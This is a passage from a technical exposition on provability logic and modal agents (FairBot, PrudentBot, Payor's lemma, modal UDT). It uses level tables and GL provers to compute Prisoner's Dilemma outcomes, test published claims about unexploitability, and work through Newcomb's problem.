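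The procedure always halts because each boxed formula can change only once, from true to false. Once φ is false at some level, □φ is false at every later level. If no boxed formula changes from one level to the next, the moves don't change either, so nothing can change after that. Until then, at least one boxed formula changes at each new level. A match with N boxed formulas therefore settles by level N, which is N + 1 rows counting level 0.

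Each row takes one pass through the equations, so the work grows at most with roughly the square of their total length. This is far better than the worst case for GL, which is PSPACE-complete. That worst case arises from formulas whose variables could stand for any sentence, whereas the equations in a match determine every variable.

The table also gives the fixed point. Every closed formula has a normal form, which is an equivalent formula in GL built from ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on using "and", "or" and "not". Each formula in this series stays true for one level longer than the one before, so combinations of them can produce any column that eventually stops changing. Two closed formulas with the same column are equivalent, because "one if and only if the other" is true at every level and PA therefore proves it. FairBot's column is C at level 0 and D from then on, so its formula is □⊥. ContraryBot's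 column is D at levels 0 and 1 and C from then on, so its formula is ¬□□⊥. The five-step argument produced the same two formulas.

### FairBot and PrudentBot

FairBot's move against DefectBot is □⊥, and its move against itself satisfies p ↔ □p:

| Level | FairBot against DefectBot | FairBot against FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C |
| 1 | D | C |
| 2 | D | C |

At level 0 FairBot cooperates with everyone, because an inconsistent PA would prove that everyone cooperates. Against DefectBot, it defects from level 1 on. When FairBot plays itself, its cooperation at level 0 makes □p true at level 1, so it cooperates there too, and the same step repeats at every later level. Löb's theorem follows by the same reasoning in this setting. If □φ → φ is true at every level, then φ is true at level 0 because □φ is true there, which makes □φ and therefore φ true at level 1, and so on for every later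 level.

PrudentBot's formula is □q ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬d), where q means that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and d means that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Against CooperateBot, q and d are both true, so the first condition always holds. Inside the second box, ¬□⊥ → ¬d becomes ¬□⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥, so PrudentBot's move is □□⊥. Against DefectBot, q and d are both false, so the first condition becomes □⊥ and the second always holds. PrudentBot's move is therefore □⊥.

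| Level | □⊥ | □□⊥ | PrudentBot against CooperateBot | PrudentBot against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | false | true | C | D |
| 2 | false | false | D | D |
| 3 | false | false | D | D |

PrudentBot defects against both CooperateBot and DefectBot, but its action against CooperateBot settles only at level 2. It defects against CooperateBot because PA+1 does not prove that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. Proving that no such proof exists requires proving that PA+1 is consistent, and PA+2 is the first system that does this.

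Against FairBot or another PrudentBot, the calculation needs the opponent's move against DefectBot. The two previous tables show that this is □⊥ in both cases, so one table covers both matches:

| Level | Opponent against DefectBot | ¬□⊥ → ¬d | PrudentBot | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | true | C | C |
| 1 | D | true | C | C |
| 2 | D | true | C | C |

The opponent cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, but this doesn't violate PrudentBot's second condition, because ¬□⊥ is false at level 0 and so the if–then statement is true there whatever the opponent does. PrudentBot searches for this proof in PA+1 so that level 0 doesn't count. The second condition then holds at every level, which leaves only □q, and the match runs like FairBot against FairBot.

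### Changing the strength of PrudentBot's searches

Suppose PrudentBot used PA for both searches. Its formula would be □q ∧ □¬d. Against DefectBot its move is still □⊥, but this is what happens when it plays itself:

| Level | Its move against DefectBot | □¬d | Its move against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | true | C |
| 1 | D | false | D |
| 2 | D | false | D |

Level 0 now counts. The agent cooperates with DefectBot there, so ¬d is false at level 0 and □¬d is false from level 1 on, and so both copies defect. Barasz and colleagues warn that PrudentBot no longer cooperates with itself if the second search is no stronger than the first.

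At level 0 every boxed formula is true, so a modal agent makes the same move there against every opponent. PA can't prove that the agent makes the other move against anyone. A comment in the discussion under the 2013 draft by Barasz and colleagues states the general rule that the only move PA can ever prove for a modal agent is the one it would make if PA were inconsistent. The PA-only PrudentBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates in one match and defects in another. No modal agent can satisfy both conditions, so this PrudentBot defects against all of them, including FairBot.

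Strengthening the second search has the opposite effect. When a reader of the draft asked whether two PrudentBots cooperate if they use systems of different strength, Patrick LaVictoire first answered yes, then corrected himself. They cooperate only if each one's second system can prove the consistency of the system that the other uses for its first search. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+1 therefore doesn't cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2. The stronger agent's move against DefectBot is □□⊥, which is still C at level 1. The weaker agent's second search ignores level 0 but not level 1, so the weaker agent defects from level 2 on, and the stronger agent therefore defects from level 3 on.

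LaVictoire said that for a real contest he would probably keep PA for the first search and use PA+N, with some large N, for the second. With N = 100, this PrudentBot cooperates with the original and with one that uses PA+99 for the first search and PA+1000 for the second. It remains unexploitable because it cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent does.

The same discussion includes the false claim that PA+2 always decides PrudentBot's move. The claim holds for the matches above, but the table for the opponent □□□⊥ ∧ □q refutes it. This opponent is FairBot with an extra condition that fails from level 3 on. Its move against DefectBot is □⊥, so PrudentBot's second condition holds at every level. The two agents cooperate at levels 0, 1 and 2. At level 3 the opponent defects while PrudentBot still cooperates, and PrudentBot defects only from level 4 on. PA+4 is thus the first system that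 proves PrudentBot's defection, and adding more boxes to the extra condition can delay this arbitrarily.

### Testing published claims

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent would treat DefectBot, a player that isn't in the game. One later proposal tries to avoid this check because its author worried that a real opponent might notice that the match was artificial and behave differently. The proposed agent searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with it, first in a weak system and then in a strong one. It cooperates if it finds a proof only in the strong system, and otherwise defects. It is meant to exploit opponents whose cooperation is easy to prove and cooperate with those whose cooperation is harder to prove.

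The author's first example uses PA as the weak system and PA+1 as the strong one. The formula is then ¬□q ∧ □(¬□⊥ → q), and the agent has rank 0. Its matches come out as follows:

| Level | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against itself | Against FairBot | FairBot's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | D | D | D | C |
| 1 | D | C | C | D | D |
| 2 | D | D | C | D | D |
| 3 | D | D | C | D | D |

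The column for DefectBot changes twice, from D to C and back. Each boxed formula changes only once, but a combination of them can change more than once, so the procedure tracks the boxed formulas rather than the moves.

The author correctly claimed that the agent defects against CooperateBot, never cooperates with a defector, and cooperates with itself. Its cooperation with itself starts only at level 1, so it is provable in PA+1 but not in PA, as the two searches require. The author also expected versions that use different systems to cooperate, provided that each agent's strong system can prove that the other's weak search fails. This condition is needed because if one agent uses PA and PA+1 and the other uses PA+1 and PA+2, both defect.

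The claim about FairBot fails, because no FairBot with a reliable proof system cooperates with the two-search agent. The table shows mutual defection for a FairBot that uses PA, and the stronger systems that the author expected to produce mutual cooperation don't help. Suppose a FairBot with some reliable system T did cooperate. It would have found a proof in T that the two-search agent cooperates. PA can check that proof, because checking a given proof is a finite calculation, so PA proves that this FairBot cooperates. But then the two-search agent's weak search succeeds and it defects, which contradicts what T proved.

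The author argued that the weak search could never succeed, since success would mean that the opponent was being exploited. People who trust the systems can accept this, but FairBot would need to prove in its own system that the weak search fails. The author left this step as a technical detail that would probably work out. The argument above doesn't rule out another version the author suggested, in which both searches use PA but the first stops at a much shorter proof length, because a short search can miss a proof that exists.

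A theorem by Barasz and colleagues predicts the result for the ordinary FairBot: if PA proves that a rank-0 agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that it cooperates with CooperateBot. To see this in the table, suppose a rank-0 agent cooperates with FairBot at every level. Then FairBot also cooperates at every level, so its column is identical to CooperateBot's. A rank-0 agent's formula depends only on that column, so the agent must treat the two alike. PrudentBot can treat them differently only because it also looks at their moves against DefectBot.

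The same theorem applies to another rank-0 agent, proposed in the discussion under the 2013 draft. This agent cooperates if PA is consistent and PA proves that both players make the same move. It cooperates with itself and defects against CooperateBot, so FairBot defects against it. Its proposer blamed FairBot, arguing that if PA were inconsistent, FairBot would act like CooperateBot and a sensible agent would exploit it. FairBot can't rule this case out, so it in effect defects against agents because of a move they would make only if PA were inconsistent. LaVictoire found this argument interesting but still thought that a good decision theory should achieve cooperation with FairBot.

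The same method can check agents from outside this group. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study agents that search for proofs only up to a fixed length. One of their open problems pairs a limited FairBot with a limited version of the agent ¬□¬q, which defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. They conjecture that FairBot defects and the other agent cooperates. Without the length limit, computing the match takes three rows. At level 0 FairBot cooperates and the other agent defects. At level 1 FairBot defects and the other agent cooperates, and level 2 is the same. The unlimited agents thus behave as conjectured, though this doesn't prove the conjecture for the limited ones.

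Another of their agents defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. Its formula is ¬□(p → ¬q), where p stands for its own cooperation and q for the opponent's. Critch and colleagues give its match with CooperateBot as an easy exercise and answer that both cooperate, but in the table the agent defects. At level 0 the boxed formula is true, so the agent defects and p is false. An if–then statement with a false "if" part is true, so p → ¬q is true at level 0 whatever the opponent does, and the boxed formula is still true at level 1. The same reasoning applies at every later level, so the agent always defects, just as DefectBot does.

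The answer still fails with a length limit on proofs if the limit is large. A short proof that the agent defects can be extended by a few lines into a proof of the if–then statement the agent looks for, and finding that proof makes it defect. The paper's own version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs applies to self-fulfilling statements of this kind, so the agent defects. The argument also answers one of the paper's open problems, the match between this agent and the limited FairBot. Both defect, because FairBot never cooperates with a defector.

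### The Haskell program

Mihály Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote their program in Haskell. Like the table method, it uses the possible-worlds semantics of GL instead of searching for proofs. The user describes two agents by their modal formulas, including the simpler agents those formulas mention, and the program returns each agent's move against the other. LaVictoire wrote in his announcement of the 2013 draft that the program handles any two "reasonably simple" modal agents. The authors used it to double-check the results they had proved by hand, and published the code.

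The program also helped them find PrudentBot. LaVictoire's earlier agent Masquerade had most of the properties the group wanted, but it did not cooperate with the original FairBot. According to LaVictoire, the group found nothing better until it had the program. MIRI's history credits PrudentBot to Paul Christiano, who came up with it near the end of the April 2013 workshop. The program let the group test an idea for an agent by typing in a formula instead of working out a separate argument about provability for each match.

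LaVictoire and colleagues call the calculation efficient, and *A primer on provability logic* reports that the program was fast enough to verify all the paper's examples.

LessWrong was running a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament between ordinary programs when the draft appeared, and a reader asked how a real PrudentBot would do. LaVictoire said he wouldn't enter an agent that searches through proofs, because it would always run out of time before it found the kind of proof that Löb's theorem guarantees. He suggested that the organisers could instead accept modal formulas as entries and compute the outcomes themselves, or that the entries could be programs that check whether the opponent's code is written in an agreed modal format and, if so, compute the outcome from the two formulas. The second option has some of CliqueBot's brittleness, since an opponent that behaves like a modal agent but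 is written in another format would fail the check.

In either case, someone has to supply the formulas, because the program can't extract them from arbitrary source code. It assumes that each formula correctly describes its agent, so a misplaced "not", or PA where the designer meant PA+1, produces a correct answer about a different agent. The program also gives no proof lengths, because it never constructs a proof. It can establish that two FairBots cooperate if their searches are unlimited, but not how far a real FairBot would have to search to find the proof.

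## Questions about all opponents at once

The table method works because the user supplies both players' formulas, so both moves come out as closed formulas. A claim such as "no opponent can exploit FairBot" covers infinitely many matches, so no number of tables can establish it. Such a claim can instead be expressed with a variable. Let q stand for whichever sentence says that the opponent cooperates with this agent. If GL proves a formula containing q, then PA proves the formula whatever sentence q stands for. The claim then holds for every opponent, including those that are not modal agents.

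If GL does not prove the formula, Solovay's completeness theorem gives a sentence S for which PA does not prove it either. An agent that cooperates with everyone if S is true and defects against everyone if S is false has S as its move, so PA cannot prove the general claim for that opponent. The same holds when the formula has a second variable for the opponent's move against DefectBot, because an opponent can treat different players differently.

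### How a prover for GL works

Checking every possible counterexample up to the size limit would be hopelessly slow. Practical provers build only the counterexample that the formula forces on them. Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2023), in *Mechanising Gödel–Löb Provability Logic in HOL Light*, built such a prover inside HOL Light, a proof assistant with a very small core that checks every step. Their method comes from a proof system by the logician Sara Negri. The prover assumes that the formula is false at some world w and works out what else must then be true or false, and where:

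1. Break up "and", "or", "not" and "if–then" in the usual way. If there are two ways for a statement to hold, try both.
2. If □A is true at x and y is accessible from x, then A is true at y.
3. If □A is false at x, add a new world y, accessible from x, where A is false and □A is true.
4. If y is accessible from x and z from y, then z is accessible from x.

An attempt to build a countermodel fails when it makes some formula both true and false at the same world. If every attempt fails, no countermodel exists and the formula being tested is a theorem. If an attempt has not failed and no rule can add anything to it, its worlds form a countermodel.

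Only rule 3 is specific to GL. In most modal logics, A would just be false in the new world. In a finite model without loops, □A can also be true there, and this extra information is another form of Löb's axiom.

For example, the rules prove Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥. Suppose the formula is false at w. Then □⊥ is false and □¬□⊥ is true at w. By rule 3, there is a world y, accessible from w, where □⊥ is true. By rule 2, ¬□⊥ is also true at y, so □⊥ is false there. This contradiction shows that the formula is a theorem.

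Maggesi and Perini Brogi first tried HOL Light's general-purpose automation on the definition of truth in a model. It could not prove even □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥, a basic instance of Löb's axiom. Their specialised prover re-proved all 56 of their test lemmas in about 3.5 seconds. When it succeeds, it produces a HOL Light theorem, so a bug in the search cannot make it certify a false formula. Their guarantee that the search always stops comes from Negri's pen-and-paper proof.

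The 2023 version returned countermodels without certifying them. *A Modular Framework for Proof-Search via Formalised Modal Completeness in HOL Light*, by Bilotta, Maggesi and Perini Brogi, describes its successor, HOLMS, which extends the method to seven modal logics and makes the search for GL substantially faster. After a failed search in GL, HOL Light now also proves that the extracted model makes the formula false. One of the paper's sample theorems is □¬□¬a → □b, which says that if PA proves that some sentence is unprovable, then PA proves everything.

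### What a variable costs

Settling a match takes time that grows roughly with the square of the length of its equations. In GL, formulas without variables need only polynomial time, but allowing even one variable makes the logic PSPACE-complete, according to *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic* (2013). GL's variable-free formulas are easy because a single chain of levels represents every model. In K, the basic modal logic, which puts no conditions on accessibility, formulas without variables are already as hard as the full logic, as *The closed fragment of IL is PSPACE hard* (2020) notes.

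The polynomial-time result also depends on having a fixed number of kinds of box. Japaridze's logic GLP has infinitely many, for stronger and stronger notions of provability, and deciding its variable-free formulas is PSPACE-complete. With any fixed number of boxes, the problem is again polynomial. Modal agents need only one box, because "PA+1 proves φ" can be written as □(¬□⊥ → φ).

Claims about a rank-0 agent are easier to decide if they only have to hold for *modal* opponents. A modal opponent's move is a closed formula, so q stands for a column of the table, and we again need to consider only chains as models. A countermodel then needs at most one more level than the formula has boxed parts, and a computer can check a proposed countermodel quickly. The problem is therefore in co-NP, as is testing whether a propositional formula is a tautology.

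The two questions can have different answers. For every modal opponent, PA proves □(□q → ¬q) ∨ □(□¬q → q), because the opponent either defects at level 0, which makes the first disjunct true at every level, or cooperates there, which does the same for the second. GL does not prove this formula, because it fails at a world that can access two endpoints, one where q is true and one where q is false.

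### Unexploitability and the logic of true principles

FairBot cooperates exactly when □q is true, so the claim "FairBot is unexploitable" becomes □q → q.

GL does not prove this. The prover makes □q true and q false at w, and then no rule applies, because there is no false boxed formula that would require a second world. The countermodel is a single world with nothing accessible from it. This world is level 0, where PA is inconsistent and FairBot finds a "proof" that even DefectBot cooperates.

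By Löb's theorem, PA proves □q → q only if it proves q, so it can prove that a given opponent doesn't exploit FairBot only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but no PA+n can rule out exploitation by every opponent. The opponent whose formula is □…□⊥ with n boxes always defects. FairBot's move against it is the same formula with one more box, so proving that FairBot defects amounts to proving that PA+n is consistent, which PA+n cannot do.

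Anyone who trusts PA nevertheless believes □q → q for every q. Solovay also found a logic that includes this principle, called GLS. GL contains the principles that PA can prove for every choice of sentences, and GLS contains those that are *true* for every choice. The axioms of GLS are the theorems of GL and every formula □A → A. Its only rule is to infer B from A and A → B. It omits GL's other rule, which infers □A from a theorem A, because that rule together with □A → A leads to a contradiction.

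De Almeida Borges and Joosten (2021), in *An Escape from Vardanyan's Theorem*, point out that the decidability of GLS is surprising. The definition of GLS refers to truth in arithmetic, and Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. But a prover for GL is enough to decide GLS, because GLS proves a formula exactly when GL proves that the assumptions □B → B, one for each boxed part □B of the formula, together imply it. For FairBot the only boxed part is □q, so the test formula is (□q → q) → (□q → q), a tautology.

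The same test works for every modal agent. If φ is the agent's formula, then the agent is unexploitable exactly if GLS proves φ → q. If GLS does not prove it, Solovay's theorem supplies sentences that make it false, and so an opponent that really does exploit the agent. Three more cases show the range:

- The agent □□q passes. Its boxed parts give the assumptions □□q → □q and □q → q, which together imply □□q → q.
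- ContraryBot, with the formula ¬□q, fails. If q is a contradiction, then ¬□q is true and q is false, so DefectBot exploits it.
- JustBot, an agent from the paper by Barasz and colleagues, also fails. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with *FairBot*. With f for that cooperation, the claim is □f → q, and nothing connects f with q.

Barasz and colleagues describe an opponent that exploits JustBot by cooperating only with FairBot, which it recognises by its code, and defecting against every other program. No modal agent can do this, because JustBot makes the same moves as FairBot and modal agents treat players that make the same moves alike. JustBot is therefore exploitable in general but safe against modal agents, so a claim of safety has to specify the opponents.

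### Payor's agent and Payor's lemma

Variables also let a prover compare definitions. Payor's agent, with the condition p ↔ □(□p → q), is FairBot by the uniqueness of fixed points. A prover can also check this directly: assume that the condition holds at the current world and at all accessible ones, and test whether p ↔ □q follows. One GL formula expresses this for all opponents. A comment under *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, the 2023 post in which Critch introduced Payor's lemma, gives the proof in essentially these steps:

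1. p → □p, because p is equivalent to a boxed formula.
2. p → □q. If p holds, then so do □(□p → q) and, by line 1 and Löb's third fact, □□p. Distribution gives □q.
3. □q → p. Since q implies □p → q, □q implies □(□p → q), which is equivalent to p.

Line 2 does not establish p → q, and the commenter wondered whether it was still enough for unexploitability. It is enough if we trust PA, because if the agent cooperates, then PA proves that the opponent cooperates, so the opponent does. GL gives p → □q, and the step from □q to q requires GLS.

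None of the three lines uses Löb's axiom, but the proof of the converse, that an agent defined as FairBot satisfies Payor's condition, does. That proof has to derive □q from □(□□q → q). The latter implies □(□q → q), because □q implies □□q, and Löb's axiom then gives □q.

This explains why Payor's lemma, which derives x from □(□x → x) → x, has such a short proof. Critch reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that the group cooperates if it verifies that it will. By the lemma, a group cooperates if verifying its own trustworthiness would lead it to cooperate.

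Critch's first post applies the lemma to three agents that may use three different proof systems. Let E be "all three cooperate", and let □E mean that each of the three systems proves E. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves □E → E. Together these conditions give □(□E → E) → E, and the lemma yields E. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for this proof, compared with about 18 for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

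A reader objected that □E → E is also true when no proof of E exists, so an agent that could prove there was no such proof would cooperate for a bad reason. The sample theorem from HOLMS answers this objection. Substituting ¬E for a shows that PA can prove that E is unprovable only if PA is inconsistent, so the agent never cooperates for this reason. However, the person who answered the reader called "if–then" a "poor man's counterfactual", because "if I cooperate, then they will" counts as true whenever the speaker defects.

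*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* offers another measure of simplicity, the number of worlds visited before reaching a contradiction. Suppose x ↔ □(□x → x) holds at every world but x is false at u. Then □(□x → x) is false at u, so □x is true and x is false at some world v accessible from u. Since x is false at v, the same step gives a world t, accessible from v, where x is false. But □x is true at v, so x must also be true at t, which is a contradiction two worlds beyond u. The post's proof for FairBot's usual definition uses four worlds and an extra self-referring sentence.

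The short proof works in any possible-worlds model, even one with loops, but FairBot's equation, x ↔ □x, can leave the outcome open when there are loops. If x is false at a world, it is also false at some world accessible from there, and so on. This regress has to end if the model is finite and has no loops. At a world that can access only itself, x can be true or false, which is the same ambiguity as in "do what the other does". FairBot's equation needs Löb's axiom to exclude such worlds, but Payor's equation settles the outcome without it.

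The author first treated the "Payorian FairBot" as a new agent, but withdrew this claim in a July 2026 follow-up post titled "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot". The shallower proof is easier for a person to follow, but the agent makes the same moves under either description.

### How many FairBots there are

A commenter on *is there only one fairbot* who worked with Claude listed four unexploitable rank-0 agents of modal depth 1 (no boxes inside boxes): ⊥, □⊥, □q ∧ ¬□⊥ and □q.

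The list comes from enumerating the possible agents at depth 1, where an agent's formula can only combine □q, □¬q and □⊥. These distinguish four situations, and an agent plays either C or D in each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 agents.

| What PA proves about the opponent | Can the opponent be defecting? | An unexploitable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, because PA is inconsistent | The situation never occurs | may choose C or D |
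| Only that it cooperates | No | may choose C or D |
| Only that it defects | Yes | must choose D |
| Neither | Yes; □⊥ is an example | must choose D |

Two free choices leave four agents. Choosing C in both of the first two rows gives □q, and the other combinations give the rest of the list. Against a copy of itself, an agent that chooses D in the first row defects at level 0 and keeps defecting, because PA can never prove that it cooperates. The agent □⊥ cooperates at level 0 and defects at every later level, and only □q cooperates at every level.

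From depth 2 on, FairBot is no longer the only unexploitable agent that cooperates with itself. The commenter's counterexamples were □□q, □□□q and so on, and the FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1. The post's author suggested that □□q differs from FairBot because PA+1 cannot prove □□q unexploitable. This is correct against DefectBot, since PA+1 proves that FairBot defects, but proving that □□q defects requires PA+2. The difference disappears when all opponents are considered, because no PA+n proves even FairBot unexploitable.

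The author had hoped for a way to enumerate inequivalent agents by depth. The calculation for depth 1 extends to depth 2, where an agent can also react to what PA proves about PA's proofs. Accessible worlds fall into eight kinds, according to the opponent's move and which row of the table holds there. An agent's situation is the set of kinds it can access, and 85 such sets are possible in a transitive model without loops. There are therefore 2⁸⁵ inequivalent agents of depth at most 2. An unexploitable agent must defect in the 41 situations where the opponent may really be defecting, which leaves 44 free choices and 2⁴⁴ unexploitable agents. Following each agent's play against itself from level to level shows that 9 × 2³⁹ of these, almost five trillion, cooperate with themselves.

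Many of these agents differ only in situations that cannot arise. In 23 of the 44 free situations, PA would have to prove something false. The differences still matter to opponents that search for proofs, because PA cannot prove that those situations never arise. PrudentBot defects against □□q because of such a difference.

### Claims about every formula

A prover can test one agent's formula against all opponents, but it cannot test every possible agent's formula against a given opponent. For example, Barasz and colleagues proved that any rank-0 agent that provably cooperates with FairBot also provably cooperates with CooperateBot. A GL prover can confirm this for any particular formula φ, but the theorem covers infinitely many formulas, and GL has no variable that stands for a formula with a gap in it.

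Barasz and colleagues proved the theorem by hand in a few lines, applying the argument from the table to PA. If PA proves p, "X cooperates with FairBot", then it also proves □p, which is FairBot's reply. X's formula then has a provably true input against FairBot, just as it does against CooperateBot, so PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

The theorem requires that PA *prove* that the agent cooperates with FairBot, which is also the condition for FairBot to cooperate back. Cooperation without such a proof is not enough, since ContraryBot has rank 0, cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot, but FairBot defects against it. The theorem therefore rules out *mutual* cooperation with FairBot for any rank-0 agent that defects against CooperateBot.

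This one short proof settles questions that people later approached agent by agent. In the discussion of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, the author proposed a PrudentBot that needs no DefectBot for comparison. It cooperates if PA proves both that the opponent would cooperate given a proof of the agent's cooperation, and that the opponent would defect given a proof of its defection:

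p ↔ □(□p → q) ∧ □(□¬p → ¬q).

The author later found that the agent does not reach mutual cooperation with FairBot, because the reasoning needs PA's consistency at a point where it is not available. The agent's formula mentions only the two players' moves, so the agent has rank 0. Against CooperateBot, its second condition fails at level 0, where □¬p and q are both true, so it defects from level 1 on. By the theorem, it therefore cannot achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot. The theorem also applies to SharkBot, another proposal in the thread without a third player. Its proposer expected it to cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot, but if it does both, FairBot does not cooperate with it.

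### Quantifying over agents

In the universal claims so far, the quantifier is outside the formula, and a person or a program checks whether φ holds for every q. Barasz and colleagues suggested an agent that cooperates only with provably unexploitable opponents. Its own formula would need "for every agent y" inside a box, which would put it in quantified provability logic.

After Solovay's success, logicians hoped that GL plus the ordinary rules for "for all" would capture the quantified laws of provability. De Almeida Borges and Joosten recount how this failed. Franco Montagna found a law that this system misses. Sergei Artemov then proved that arithmetic cannot even define the set of true quantified principles, the counterpart of GLS. Vardanyan and Vann McGee independently showed that the set of provable principles is Π⁰₂-complete, which makes its members as hard to recognise as programs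 that halt on every input. Vardanyan also proved that this holds even for formulas with a single one-place predicate and no nested boxes. *No Escape from Vardanyan's Theorem*, by Albert Visser and Maartje de Jonge, extends the result to most other theories.

Some restricted languages have decidable provability logics. Artemov and Giorgi Japaridze showed that the fragment with only one object variable is decidable. De Almeida Borges and Joosten allow any number of variables, but build formulas only from ⊤, predicates, "and", "for all" and ◇, where ◇φ means that φ is consistent with the theory. Their system, QRC₁, proves statements of the form φ ⊢ ψ, with both sides in this language. For example, it proves ◇∀xφ ⊢ ∀x◇φ, which says that if all instances of φ are consistent together, then each is consistent by itself. The converse does not hold in general.

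De Almeida Borges and Joosten proved that QRC₁ is decidable and that it captures exactly the laws of provability that can be stated in its language. Nedeljković (2026) showed in *A Sequent Calculus for the Quantified Reflection Calculus QRC1* that deciding it is NP-complete for the standard vocabularies, so every theorem has a proof short enough for a computer to check quickly. If PSPACE is larger than NP, as most complexity theorists expect, QRC₁ is easier to decide than GL despite its quantifiers. According to Nedeljković, Vardanyan's argument needs self-referring sentences that describe computations, and that construction does not work in a language without negation and implication.

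The restriction also removes most of what is needed to define modal agents. QRC₁ can just about express FairBot if a predicate stands for the opponent's *defection*, because FairBot defects exactly when that defection is consistent with PA. It cannot express PrudentBot, which defects when either of two conditions fails, because QRC₁ has no "or". Unexploitability is an if–then statement about every opponent, so QRC₁ cannot express the agent that Barasz and colleagues had in mind either.

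### Arbitrary programs

Modal formulas describe only a small class of programs. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute, such as whether a program behaves like FairBot or whether it ever cooperates with DefectBot.

Unexploitability is undecidable even for programs that always return a move. For any program M, one can build a player that runs M for as many steps as the opponent's code has characters. The player cooperates if M has halted by then and otherwise defects, so it always returns a move. If M never halts, the player defects against everyone and nobody can exploit it. If M halts after a million steps, a DefectBot padded with a million characters of comments exploits the player. A procedure that decided unexploitability for such players would therefore decide whether M halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure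 can do that for every M.

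## Computing choices in decision problems

The method for computing matches also works for a single agent in a world whose outcome depends on its action. The world may contain a copy of the agent or a prediction of its choice, so the agent has to reason partly about itself. In Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), the world is a program that calls the agent's program as a subroutine, and the agent knows the source code of both. The agent uses the halting oracle to check whether a proof exists.

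Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. Soares and Fallenstein explain its two main ideas in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). An agent should choose a whole policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation. It should also treat its choice as the output of an algorithm, so that the choice determines what every copy of that algorithm does. In 2014 Slepnev proposed restating the halting-oracle model in provability logic. Fallenstein, who called this "the right tool for the job" in *A primer on provability logic*, worked out the general definitions.

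### Agents and worlds as formulas

Suppose an agent has m possible actions, and there are n possible outcomes, ranked from best to worst. Let aᵢ mean "the agent takes action i" and uⱼ mean "outcome j occurs". A modal decision problem consists of n formulas Pⱼ(a₁, …, aₘ), each giving the condition for outcome j. A decision theory consists of m formulas Tᵢ(u₁, …, uₙ), each giving the condition for action i. GL must prove that the agent takes exactly one action and that exactly one outcome occurs.

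The decision theory's formulas must be fully modalized, but the problem's formulas need not be. The world can run the agent's program and use the result. If the agent also ran the world's program, neither program would finish, so the agent can only look for proofs about the world.

An agent in a world satisfies both sets of equations:

Aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(U₁, …, Uₙ) and Uⱼ ↔ Pⱼ(A₁, …, Aₘ).

Substituting the outcomes into the action equations leaves every variable inside a box. By the fixed point theorem, the equations have exactly one solution up to equivalence, so a given theory takes exactly one action in a given problem. We find this action using the table of levels as before, except that at each level we compute the action before the outcome.

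Modal UDT is a decision theory of this kind. It works as follows:

1. Start with the best outcome.
2. Go through the actions in a fixed order. If PA proves "if the agent takes this action, this outcome occurs", take the action and stop.
3. If no action passes, move to the next-best outcome and repeat step 2.
4. If no action passes for any outcome, take a default action.

Each test in step 2 is a boxed formula, □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ). The agent doesn't need to be told where its copies are, because a proof about the outcome has to take them into account. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a blackmailer who has the agent's source code. The blackmailer can release a computer virus that costs both sides $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The blackmailer releases it only if the code shows that the agent would pay. PA proves that an agent that refuses to pay never faces the virus. Avoiding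 the virus is the best outcome, so the agent refuses.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take one or both of two boxes. The first box contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In Slepnev's version, the predictor runs the agent's program, so the prediction is always right.

Let p mean that the agent takes only the second box ("one-boxes"). To get $1,001,000, the agent would have to take both boxes after a prediction that it takes one, so the condition for this outcome is p ∧ ¬p, which is a contradiction. The condition for $1,000,000 is p, and the condition for $1,000 is ¬p. If modal UDT tries one-boxing before two-boxing, its first three tests come out like this:

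| Level | One-boxing yields $1,001,000 | Two-boxing yields $1,001,000 | One-boxing yields $1,000,000 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | one box |
| 1 | false | true | true | two boxes |
| 2 | false | false | true | one box |
| 3 | false | false | true | one box |

"True" here means that PA proves the statement, and the agent acts on the first "true" in each row. At level 0 PA proves everything. At level 1 PA proves that the agent one-boxes. It therefore also proves "two-boxing yields $1,001,000", an if-then statement whose "if" part is provably false, and the agent two-boxes. This makes the statement false at level 1, so PA no longer proves it from level 2 on. The agent then one-boxes and gets $1,000,000, and PA+2 is the first system that proves this.

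A Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of modal UDT has the same table, with "cooperate" in place of "one box". The best payoff requires one copy to defect while the other cooperates, which is impossible, so both copies cooperate.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about money. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a plausible agent that takes the $5. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "taking the $5 yields x, and taking the $10 yields y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

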